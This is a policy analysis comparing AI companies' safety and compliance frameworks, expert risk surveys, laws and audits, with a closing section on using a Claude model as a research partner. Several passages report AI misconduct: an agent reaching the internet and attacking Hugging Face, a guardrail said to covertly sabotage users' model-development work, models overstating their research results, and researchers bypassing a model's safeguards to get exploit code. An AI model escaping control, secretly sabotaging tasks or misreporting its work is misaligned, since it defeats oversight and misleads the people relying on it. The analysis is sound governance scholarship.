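Coggins and colleagues base their finding that OpenAI demands nothing partly on the framework being "nothing more than a PDF file" that the chief executive can override. Few voluntary policies could pass that test, so the finding is less informative than it sounds. The mapping of risks is more useful, but the number of missing categories, 18 or 21 out of 24, doesn't measure how much danger OpenAI ignores. Some categories, such as the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", describe changes in society that no test before release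 could detect. OpenAI's coverage of the other categories is only partial. The weapons category, for example, includes autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI doesn't commit to evaluating either.

The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier applied an outside list of 29 risks to many more documents: 21 laws, declarations, voluntary standards and company policies. A document got 0 for not addressing a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64.

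That low average doesn't show that the documents leave any risk out, because it would be low even if they divided the work perfectly. Suppose each of the 21 documents covered six of the 29 risks, with enforcement, and ignored the rest. About four documents could then cover each risk (21 × 6 ÷ 29), but the average would still be only 0.62 (6 × 3 ÷ 29).

Eleven of the 29 risks scored close to zero in all 21 documents, so no document covered them in any depth. In the imaginary division of labor, about a fifth of the scores would be 3s, but with the risks grouped into eight broad areas, only 2% of the actual scores were 3s. Economic risks had the lowest average score, at 0.30, followed by "human and societal" risks at 0.35.

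The author argues that the documents cover harms that institutions already know how to handle. AI companies run safety tests anyway, so they write rules about them. Dealing with job losses would take labor ministries and schools acting together. The author adds that no company will write binding rules about its own market power. This explanation is plausible, but the scores reflect one person's reading, and the 21 documents, chosen for their relevance to AI, exclude general criminal and consumer law, which may cover some of the same harms.

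### How severe experts think the omitted risks are

Neither of these studies measured how much the omitted risks matter. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts that question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the same 24 categories as Coggins and colleagues. Saeri also worked on the Coggins study, so the two don't independently confirm that the MIT list is the right one.

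The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy, and damage to democratic norms. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

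If an expert gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points, that person's probability of catastrophe was 15%, and the expected severity was 3.15 (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5). The researchers then averaged across experts. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, they showed the panel everyone's answers and reasons so that the experts could revise their own.

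The table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity, assuming nobody takes further AI-specific precautions. The last column compares them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

| Risk | Expected severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Place in the two companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Central, though each framework covers only some capabilities |
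| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not a listed risk, but a reason for relaxing safeguards |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Listed, except for conventional and autonomous weapons |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | Not a listed risk |
| False or misleading information, spread inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not a listed risk |

The companies' frameworks therefore leave out three of the experts' five risks. Anthropic's proposals for government regulation are similarly limited. According to *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026), the proposals name four catastrophic threats: biological misuse, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research.

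Competition is the most awkward of the three omissions. Both companies' policies treat it as an outside condition that may justify weaker safeguards, but the experts rated it as a danger in itself, and the companies help create it. It is also more a cause of harm than a kind of harm, so it would fit badly into a document built around capability thresholds.

The panel's percentages may be too high. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth.

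The comparison between risks is more reliable than the percentages, since a panel that exaggerates every risk can still rank them sensibly. These experts considered power centralization about as serious a risk as weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, they put the probability of catastrophe at 11% for power centralization and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

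The study has less information on the two harms Bengio and colleagues named, surveillance and intimate imagery. It puts surveillance in the same category as disinformation and influence. 22.1% of the experts ranked that category among their top three concerns, the third-highest share, but it is unclear how many of them had surveillance in mind. Intimate imagery has no category of its own.

Outside lists of harms have gaps too. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the harm done in reported incidents using its *Harm Taxonomy*, which builds on an older list of ten categories. The tracker's makers added categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. They say the taxonomy still does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. Someone looking for risks that a company's documents omit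 would do well to use more than one list.

### Whose harms count

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that omissions like these are not drafting accidents. They write that AI risk is the result of human choices about "what to name, measure, and address", though people talk about it as an objective property of a model. Companies build their risk lists for operational needs such as setting priorities and satisfying regulators, but the published lists also influence what everyone else regards as a risk.

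They argue that a list centered on models leads people to look for technical fixes and to give responsibility to the laboratories and their technical experts. This leaves little room to ask whose rights an AI system has violated, who should answer for it, and what the victims are owed.

The paper's example is the attack on Hugging Face. Although an independent investigation treated governance as outside its scope, it described several human design decisions that contributed to the attack, while the press wrote of a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May.

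An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute similarly predicts that AI risk management, on its present course, will fill up with practices that suit large technology companies and their technical specialists but don't reduce harm enough.

The best evidence for this view is how the documents measure harm. OpenAI's safety framework and SB 53 both measure it in casualties and money, so a system that watches an entire population may not count as a harm at all. Saeri and colleagues also counted privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, so an expert on their panel could have rated the same system as catastrophic. The choice of units largely determines which harms can appear on the list, before anyone looks at the evidence about a particular risk.

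Companies may have chosen these units for reasons other than keeping surveillance out. Deaths and dollars are easier to verify than damage to democratic norms, which matters when a state can sue over a company's promises. Every list also leaves something out. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), which draws on some 5,300 incident reports, faults even the risk assessments that consider discrimination, because they mostly treat identity categories one at a time and, when they combine them, look almost exclusively at race and gender. Domino and Weedon are right that a list reflects choices, but that alone doesn't make a particular choice wrong.

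### The case for narrow frameworks

Companies wrote their safety frameworks for harms so extreme that waiting to learn from the first case would be unacceptable. Capability thresholds suit that purpose, but they would work poorly for inequality or false information, which have many causes and no single capability to test for. Adding twenty more risks would also leave a company with fewer testers for each one, and its threat to stop development would be less credible if it applied to everything.

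Defenders of narrow frameworks can add that companies handle other harms in other ways. Coggins and colleagues record that OpenAI calls its framework one part of a larger "safety stack". OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for disallowed content, bias and the identification of people in images, although its framework required none of these tests. Anthropic has a separate usage policy, and the Mali case suggests that the company acts against surveillance that its frameworks don't list.

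But these other measures commit the companies to less. OpenAI's framework has no safeguard guidelines for the additional risks, so it doesn't require the company to hold back a model that does badly in those tests. Anthropic's threat reports describe misuse that had already begun when the company found it, and they cannot show how much misuse the company missed.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks.

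Relying on the law is especially doubtful for surveillance, because the government that would have to enforce the law is often the one doing the watching. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) looked for government uses of AI that carry unacceptable risks, and more than half of those it found involved mass biometric surveillance. The developer may be the only party able to refuse, which is a good reason for it to say in advance what it will do.

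### Which law covers intimate imagery, and who enforces it

Intimate imagery is a fairer test of the claim that other rules cover these harms, since the United States has a law written for it. The Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Federal prosecutors enforce this ban, and an offender faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule.

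This harm therefore has both a rule and an enforcer. But the Act deals with the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it. It places no duty on the company whose model produced the image, and it does not punish someone who makes an image of an adult without publishing it or threatening to.

The law of England and Wales applies earlier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offense to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney used consumer law against some toolmakers, suing the operators of 16 "nudify" websites partly under California's unfair competition law. The state has since used the same law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

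Many countries offer victims less legal protection. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, only 36% of countries have frameworks that address AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, although ordinary criminal law may cover some cases in the rest.

None of the three laws used in these examples requires a developer to test an image model before release, or to delay the release if the test goes badly. Safety frameworks contain promises of this kind, and such a promise could do some good here. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering sexual content out of a model's training data is emerging as an effective way to make such images harder to produce, and only a developer can do that. The benefit would be limited, because people who can't get the images from one model can turn to apps and freely downloadable models without safeguards, whose makers may have no framework.

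The argument for narrow frameworks is therefore stronger for intimate imagery than for surveillance, but it does not justify leaving readers to guess where a company deals with either harm. A framework could list the harms it excludes and name the policy and team responsible for each, without adding any thresholds. The EU Code also requires companies to look beyond its four compulsory risks, which gives them a natural place to cover other harms, but OpenAI's public summary has headings only for those four.

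## Whether a gap between documents shows what a company prioritizes

The paper asks what the gaps between a company's frameworks reveal about its priorities. Any answer depends on an inference, which probably runs as follows:

1. A company chooses which risks its safety framework covers.
2. The law determines which risks its compliance framework must cover.
3. If a risk appears only in the safety framework, the company included it because it cares about it. If a risk appears only in the compliance framework, the company included it because it had to.
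4. The gaps therefore show what the company cares about beyond its legal duties, and what it would leave out if it could.

The first step is mostly sound, and Anthropic describes its policy as focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. The second step needs a qualification, because the law sets only a minimum and a company can add to it. The third step is the weakest, because a company can leave a risk out of a document for reasons unrelated to how much it cares about that risk.

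The more common those other reasons are, the less a gap should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company gives cyberattacks low priority, and that companies leave low-priority risks out of their policies 80% of the time and high-priority risks 40% of the time, for unrelated reasons. If the reader then finds that cyberattacks are missing from the company's policies, they should raise the chance of low priority from 50% to 67% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4)). If they could rule out most of the unrelated reasons, so that the 40% fell to 10%, the same gap would raise it to 89% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1)). These figures are invented, but ruling out other reasons would make the gap stronger evidence whatever the figures were.

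### Other explanations for a gap

Statutory definitions explain some gaps almost completely. SB 53 does not list automated AI research among the ways a model can cause catastrophe. Anthropic's compliance framework doesn't name it, and OpenAI's gives it no separate threshold, although both companies have thresholds for it in their safety frameworks. Because both companies have this gap in documents written for the same law, the law is the likely cause. A company's own preferences would be a better explanation if only one of them had the gap.

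A statute can't explain why a risk is missing from a voluntary policy. Usually the risk is missing because it falls outside the company's own definition of severe or catastrophic harm. The company chose that definition, so this explanation supports the inference that the gap shows what the company prioritizes.

If a company's wording is weak because its lawyers are wary of enforceable promises, it should be weak on every risk, including those the company plainly cares about. OpenAI's compliance framework fits that explanation, since it makes the same general commitment on biological weapons as on manipulation. If the wording reflected the company's priorities, its promises would be firm on some risks and vague on others.

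Lawyers have reason to trim voluntary documents too. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely points out that their case is about what the company said, not whether the model is dangerous. If lawyers trim both of a company's documents equally, no gap will appear between them.

A company that withdraws a promise to run tests is probably being cautious if it keeps running them, but the risk has probably become less important to it if it stops. Outsiders can rarely find out whether the tests continued. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its safety framework and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study by the nonprofit SaferAI that scored twelve companies' policies,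 records these edits but notes that such changes may not reflect any change in practice.

Gaps caused by the timing of revisions should close when the company next updates the older document. But Anthropic's gap on cyberattacks opened when the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it was still there after four more revisions. The compliance framework also seems to have changed since December 2025. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, Anthropic linked to a copy with "feb-2026" in its file name.

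Different names for one risk are easier to deal with, because a reader can take a single incident and ask what each document would require the company to do about it. If an OpenAI model copied itself to an outside server, the event would fall under "autonomous replication and adaptation" in the safety framework and under "loss of control" in the compliance framework. The company promises only research on the first but an assessment of the second, so the gap in this case is more than a difference in labels.

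Some companies say that nobody can measure certain risks well enough yet. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rejects nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them methodologically immature. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not tracking autonomy. A company that sincerely holds this view should add the risk once good tests exist, and should not meanwhile claim to be assessing it elsewhere. OpenAI does claim to assess loss of control elsewhere, which weakens its explanation, though it also calls most of the relevant tiers exploratory.

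Lastly, a company may cover the risk in a third document, such as a usage policy or a system card. That should count against the inference only if the company commits to future work in that document. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for harmful behavior without a fixed list of dangers. SaferAI gave Anthropic no credit for this work because the company's safety framework did not mention it, and a reader could not tell whether the company still did such testing.

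Third documents are often too vague to settle the question. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's 100 largest companies, found that 71 of them reported some measures against AI risks but rarely linked a measure to a specific risk. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began with the G7 countries, introduced more structured questions in May 2026, but a company can still file a report without naming any AI risk it faces.

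Gaps would be easiest to interpret if companies explained why they left risks out. In SaferAI's study, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati developer G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but they don't explain why the risks they exclude don't meet those criteria.

### What the gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest

The inference gives a believable answer for some of the gaps at these two companies and a doubtful one for others.

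| Gap | What the inference implies | How well other evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic covers automated AI research only in its safety framework | High priority | Well. SB 53 explains its absence from the compliance framework, and Anthropic has invited close outside scrutiny of it |
| Anthropic covers cyberattacks only in its compliance framework | Low priority | Poorly. Anthropic calls large-scale discovery of software flaws a catastrophic risk |
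| OpenAI assesses loss of control only under its compliance framework | Low priority until a law required it | Partly. OpenAI lacks good tests, but has since added monitoring that neither framework requires |
| OpenAI names harmful manipulation only in its compliance framework | Low priority | Fairly well. OpenAI removed persuasion deliberately and did not replace the measurements |

Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is the clearest warning against inferring a company's priorities from a gap between its documents. The Future of Life Institute cites Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, as an example of the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. A company that gave cyberattacks low priority would be unlikely to restrict a product because of them, yet anyone who relied on the two documents alone would conclude that Anthropic cared little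 about them.

Based on the table, a risk's presence in a voluntary policy also seems to be better evidence of a company's priorities than its absence. To include a risk, a company has to write a threshold, assign staff to it and accept criticism if it falls short. It has little reason to do this for a danger it considers minor. A risk can be absent for any of the reasons above, or because nobody thought of it.

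### Documents compared with conduct

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how much companies promise in these documents. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention the subject, 50% meant that it dealt with the subject moderately well, and 100% meant that it could hardly have dealt with the subject better. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

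The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 80% and 10% on them while another scored 20% and 60%. The companies would average 45% and 40%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%.

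Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for finding risks that nobody has yet identified, and none scored more than 10%. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework promised a workstream for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, but the current version does not.

A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because the company may do more than it publishes. A company may also publish promises that it doesn't keep. The researchers scored the documents at face value, and say that nobody outside the companies can tell these cases apart without independent audits. Their benchmark was also deliberately ambitious. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

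The *AI Safety Index* assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, and no company did better than C+ overall. One area covers the published frameworks, and another, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies ran on their leading models. The table compares five companies that appear in both studies.

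| Company | Framework score (SaferAI) | Framework grade (Index) | Risk assessment grade (Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The documents are a rough guide to conduct, since the two companies with the highest framework scores also got relatively good grades for testing, and xAI is last in every column. But Meta and Google DeepMind had almost the same framework score and very different grades for testing. The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks, and SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

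The experts on the Index's panel put little trust in documents. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The report calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". By the companies' own account, their practice falls short of their documents. Of the five that answered the survey, only Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework.

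xAI's conduct in 2025 shows how a document can follow a release instead of governing it. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability. The final framework, published in August, left them out. According to SaferAI, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed to sharing its test results.

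How a company staffs its work and what it does first would be better evidence of its priorities than its documents, because those choices take money and time. The public knows very little about either. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams but gave no numbers, and the only figure in the published answers was "10+". Testing the inference would require knowing how many people work on each risk, not just the total number of safety staff.

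OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their safety tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. That period, which matters most for loss of control, therefore went largely without outside testing. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 post, describes a stricter process, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal models only in some cases, so if the company follows the new process, it now does more for those models than that framework requires. Comparing its two frameworks would not show this improvement.

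Such a comparison can also miss a failure. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models attacked Hugging Face. Company emails reportedly show executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI covers cyberattacks in both of its frameworks, with closely matching thresholds, so comparing the two would show no orphan risk there.

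### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House commitment mentioned earlier. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the text asks for four layers of control:

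- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
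- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This gives each company a third list of risks, which narrows some gaps. Anthropic's own policy has no commitment to monitor cyber risks, but the company now has one outside its compliance framework. OpenAI now has a commitment to monitor alignment, which covers part of loss of control. But the reported text does not mention nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation or automated AI research, so those gaps remain. It also has no capability thresholds, and a company could satisfy it with very light monitoring.

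The accord reveals little about what any one company prioritizes, because all six signed the same text. They also risked little by signing, since President Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

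The accord's main addition is procedural. Google, Meta and xAI have now agreed that an independent outsider should check their controls. Each scored only 10% for outside audits in SaferAI's study, because their frameworks merely raised the possibility of using outside experts. If the three companies follow through, the accord could help explain gaps in the other documents, even though its own list of risks is short.

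### Outside compliance reviews

An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could test most of the rival explanations. Unlike someone reading only the published text, the reviewer could see whether a team kept testing for a risk after the company deleted the promise, whether lawyers or safety staff asked for the deletion, and how many people worked on each danger.

Few companies had promised such reviews when SaferAI did its scoring. G42 made the strongest commitment, promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not provide for internal audits. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

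Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes closer to such a promise, though Neely notes that Anthropic still decides what falls into the categories it can redact.

The case for checking is stronger because companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report adds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there is no standard form of audit. Without a standard, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company.

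Reviewers also need to be independent, and payment from the developer complicates that. The Future of Life Institute's panel noted that developers pay some outside testers, including testers for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Payment alone does not make a review worthless, since companies in other industries pay their own auditors. But a company that can choose its reviewer can choose one who lacks the expertise to find many problems.

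More fundamentally, a compliance review compares a company's conduct with its promises, so it doesn't cover risks that the company left out. Suppose one company promises to test for ten risks and tests for nine, while another promises to test for two and does both. Only the first company would fall short in the review, even though it tested for more than four times as many risks as the second. If such reviews became routine and nothing else changed, companies would have one more reason to promise tests for fewer risks.

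Reviewers could avoid this by examining the omissions too. *Unmitigated?* proposes that reporting schemes require companies to disclose which risks they face and which measures address each one. An auditor with that information could compare a company's safety and compliance frameworks and ask for a reason wherever they differ. The company might still give a misleading reason, but it would be specific enough for the auditor to check against budgets, test records and release decisions. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could include this comparison, though the law's purpose is to check compliance and an auditor may have no duty to go further.

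## Claude Fable 5 as research and writing partner

No account of the experiment from the paper's author has turned up, so it is unknown who chose the question, what Fable 5 searched for and read, whether it sorted the risks as well as drafting the text, what the author checked, and what went wrong. It is also unknown how fully the paper disclosed the model's help. "Research and writing partner" could describe a model that polished the prose or one that did nearly everything, and the second case calls for much more careful reading.

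Fable 5 was open to the public for only three days in June 2026 and then from 1 July, so an author without early access probably did most of the work on the paper in July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July, and a comparison of company frameworks begun in the first week of the month could have been out of date before it was published.

### Release, withdrawal and return

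Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model belongs to the Mythos class, then Anthropic's most capable, and Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. The same day, Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same,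 but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic has since released newer versions, including Fable 5.2, so repeating the experiment with a current model may produce different answers.

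### Queries that an older model answered

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they detect a request that involves cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that seems meant to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic tells the user whenever this happens, and said at launch that it happened in under 5% of sessions. It deliberately set the classifiers strictly enough that they catch some harmless requests, and the one it added in late June flags more of them in routine coding and debugging. If an author asked Fable 5 for scripts to download and compare documents, that classifier could have flagged the request.

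A study of safety frameworks contains many words that such classifiers are built to detect. Anthropic lists "news, policy, and high-level descriptions of cyber activity" among the uses that its cybersecurity classifiers are not intended to block, though it acknowledges that some false alarms will occur. Biology is a bigger problem because, at launch, Anthropic sent most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and its launch post makes no exception for policy. A question about how OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons differs from Anthropic's could easily have gone to the older model.

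The 5% average is therefore a poor guide to this kind of project. Even at that rate, a project that took 40 sessions would have an 87% chance of at least one fallback (1 − 0.95^40), if the sessions were independent.

Reading a policy document doesn't require the most capable model, so a fallback does little harm in itself, but it can make the results inconsistent. If Opus 4.8 accepted "may assess" as a commitment and Fable 5 did not, biological weapons would look better covered than manipulation only because different models had read the two sets of passages. An author could avoid this by recording the fallback notices and having one model, or one person, redo the affected rows.

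Another safeguard was harder to notice. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes guardrails meant to prevent Fable 5 from helping develop frontier language models. The model's system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, says Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole but uncertain how severe that risk was. Interconnects accepts the biology and cyber filters, which are visible to users, but calls this part of the safety story damaging. Vigil Harbor's *Visible Boundaries Earn Trust*, a blog post by a user who cancelled a subscription over the policy, objects that the guardrail would silently sabotage a project instead of refusing to help. According to the post, Anthropic soon gave in and replaced the guardrail with a clear refusal.

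This guardrail was more likely to affect technical safety research than policy research, because training models to study their faults involves many of the same methods as training models to sell. Comparing published frameworks involves no model development, so the guardrail probably didn't affect that work, but users couldn't be sure while it gave them no notice. The guardrail is also further evidence that Anthropic takes the risk from automated AI research seriously, since the company restricted a product it sells because of that risk, which its compliance framework doesn't list.

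### Fable 5's research record

The claim in Anthropic's launch post closest to this work is that Fable 5 scored higher than any other model on a finance benchmark from the company Hebbia, with large gains in reasoning from documents and in reading charts and tables. That is encouraging, but the ranking doesn't measure how often its answers were wrong.

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who had early access, gives a fuller account in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. From one prompt and one piece of feedback, Fable 5 wrote what Mollick called the most sophisticated academic social science paper he had yet seen from an AI. A comment posted with the essay quotes a review by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that recommended major revision, mainly because the paper's strongest claims were not the preregistered ones. The commenter considered the paper solid but had not read all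 of it, so the recommendation is only one AI model's opinion.

Another of Mollick's tests is more instructive for anyone comparing documents. He asked for an interactive map of how far a traveler can get from various cities in a given time. Fable 5 used other AI agents, which Mollick believes were mostly copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet, to collect data on more than 2,200 flights, along with rail schedules and road speeds. The map looked finished, but Mollick noticed that the travel times for many remote places, such as Greenland, were only estimates, and he had to tell the model to look up the real ones. A table of company policies could have the same defect, because a cell that reads "not covered" looks the same whether the model read the whole document or guessed. A cheaper model may also have filled it in.

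The other test was a program for research in which people sort messy answers into categories, as they must when comparing frameworks. Fable 5 wrote a 19-page design and then worked on the software, called Concord, for nine and a half hours. Concord compares human and AI judgments and helps researchers calibrate the two. Mollick found errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for. He had spent only an hour with the results and assumed that other bugs remained.

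Mollick was most unsettled that the model made hundreds of small decisions without showing them to him. He compared himself to a patron who commissions a work and judges only the result. That may be acceptable for a map, but small decisions determine a count of orphan risks. The invented company described earlier had two, three or five orphans depending on what counted as coverage, so a model that chose that rule on its own would also have determined the finding.

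AI models did worse in tests of harder research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

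### Checking a paper of this kind

Quotations are the easiest part to verify. A checker searches for each one in a saved copy of the document, then reads the passage around it, because an accurate quotation can still mislead. For example, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on which column of a table contained the words "in conjunction with". A paper that quoted those words accurately, but as a condition on the safeguards, would have unintentionally taken OpenAI's side.

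The version date needs the same care. Anthropic's policy covered nuclear and radiological weapons until February 2026 but no longer does. A model answering from memory of the older text would report that both of Anthropic's frameworks cover those weapons, and the analysis would miss a real orphan risk. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's training data, so outsiders can't tell which versions the model has seen. Researchers can address this by giving the model the exact files, recording the version and date of each, and requiring a page reference for every answer.

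Neither check helps much with claims that something is missing, because there is no passage to quote. Every orphan risk depends on such a claim. To verify one, a checker has to read the whole document, or at least search for every name the risk might have, such as "persuasion", "influence operations" and "election interference" as well as "manipulation".

Even if the model overlooks few passages, many of the orphan risks it reports can be false. Suppose a paper looks at ten risks at each of six companies, which makes 60 cases. Both frameworks cover the risk in 40 cases, only one does in 10, and neither does in 10. The model never invents coverage, but it overlooks 5% of the coverage that exists. In about 3.8 of the 40 cases with full coverage, it will miss exactly one side (40 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and report a false orphan. It will also find about 9.5 of the 10 real orphans, so about 29% of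 the orphans it reports would be false (3.8 ÷ 13.3). The share is this high because both frameworks cover most of the risks, which gives the model many more chances to report a false orphan than to find a real one. It makes sense to check every claimed orphan by hand and only a sample of the rest.

Two people should sort the sampled cases separately, using a written rule and without seeing the model's answers. Someone who has just read "not covered" will tend to look less hard for a passage that covers the risk. Agreement on easy cases proves little, so the sample should include wording that is hard to classify, such as the discretionary promises that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found to be common.

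Suppose the two people judge 40 entries, each consisting of one risk in one document.

| | Second person: covered | Second person: not covered |
|---|---|---|
| First person: covered | 22 | 4 |
| First person: not covered | 2 | 12 |

They agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both answer "covered" more often than not. The first person does so 65% of the time (26 ÷ 40) and the second 60% (24 ÷ 40), so if they answered at random at those rates, they would still agree 53% of the time (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is 0.68 ((0.85 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53)), where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the six disagreements suggest that the rule needs tightening.

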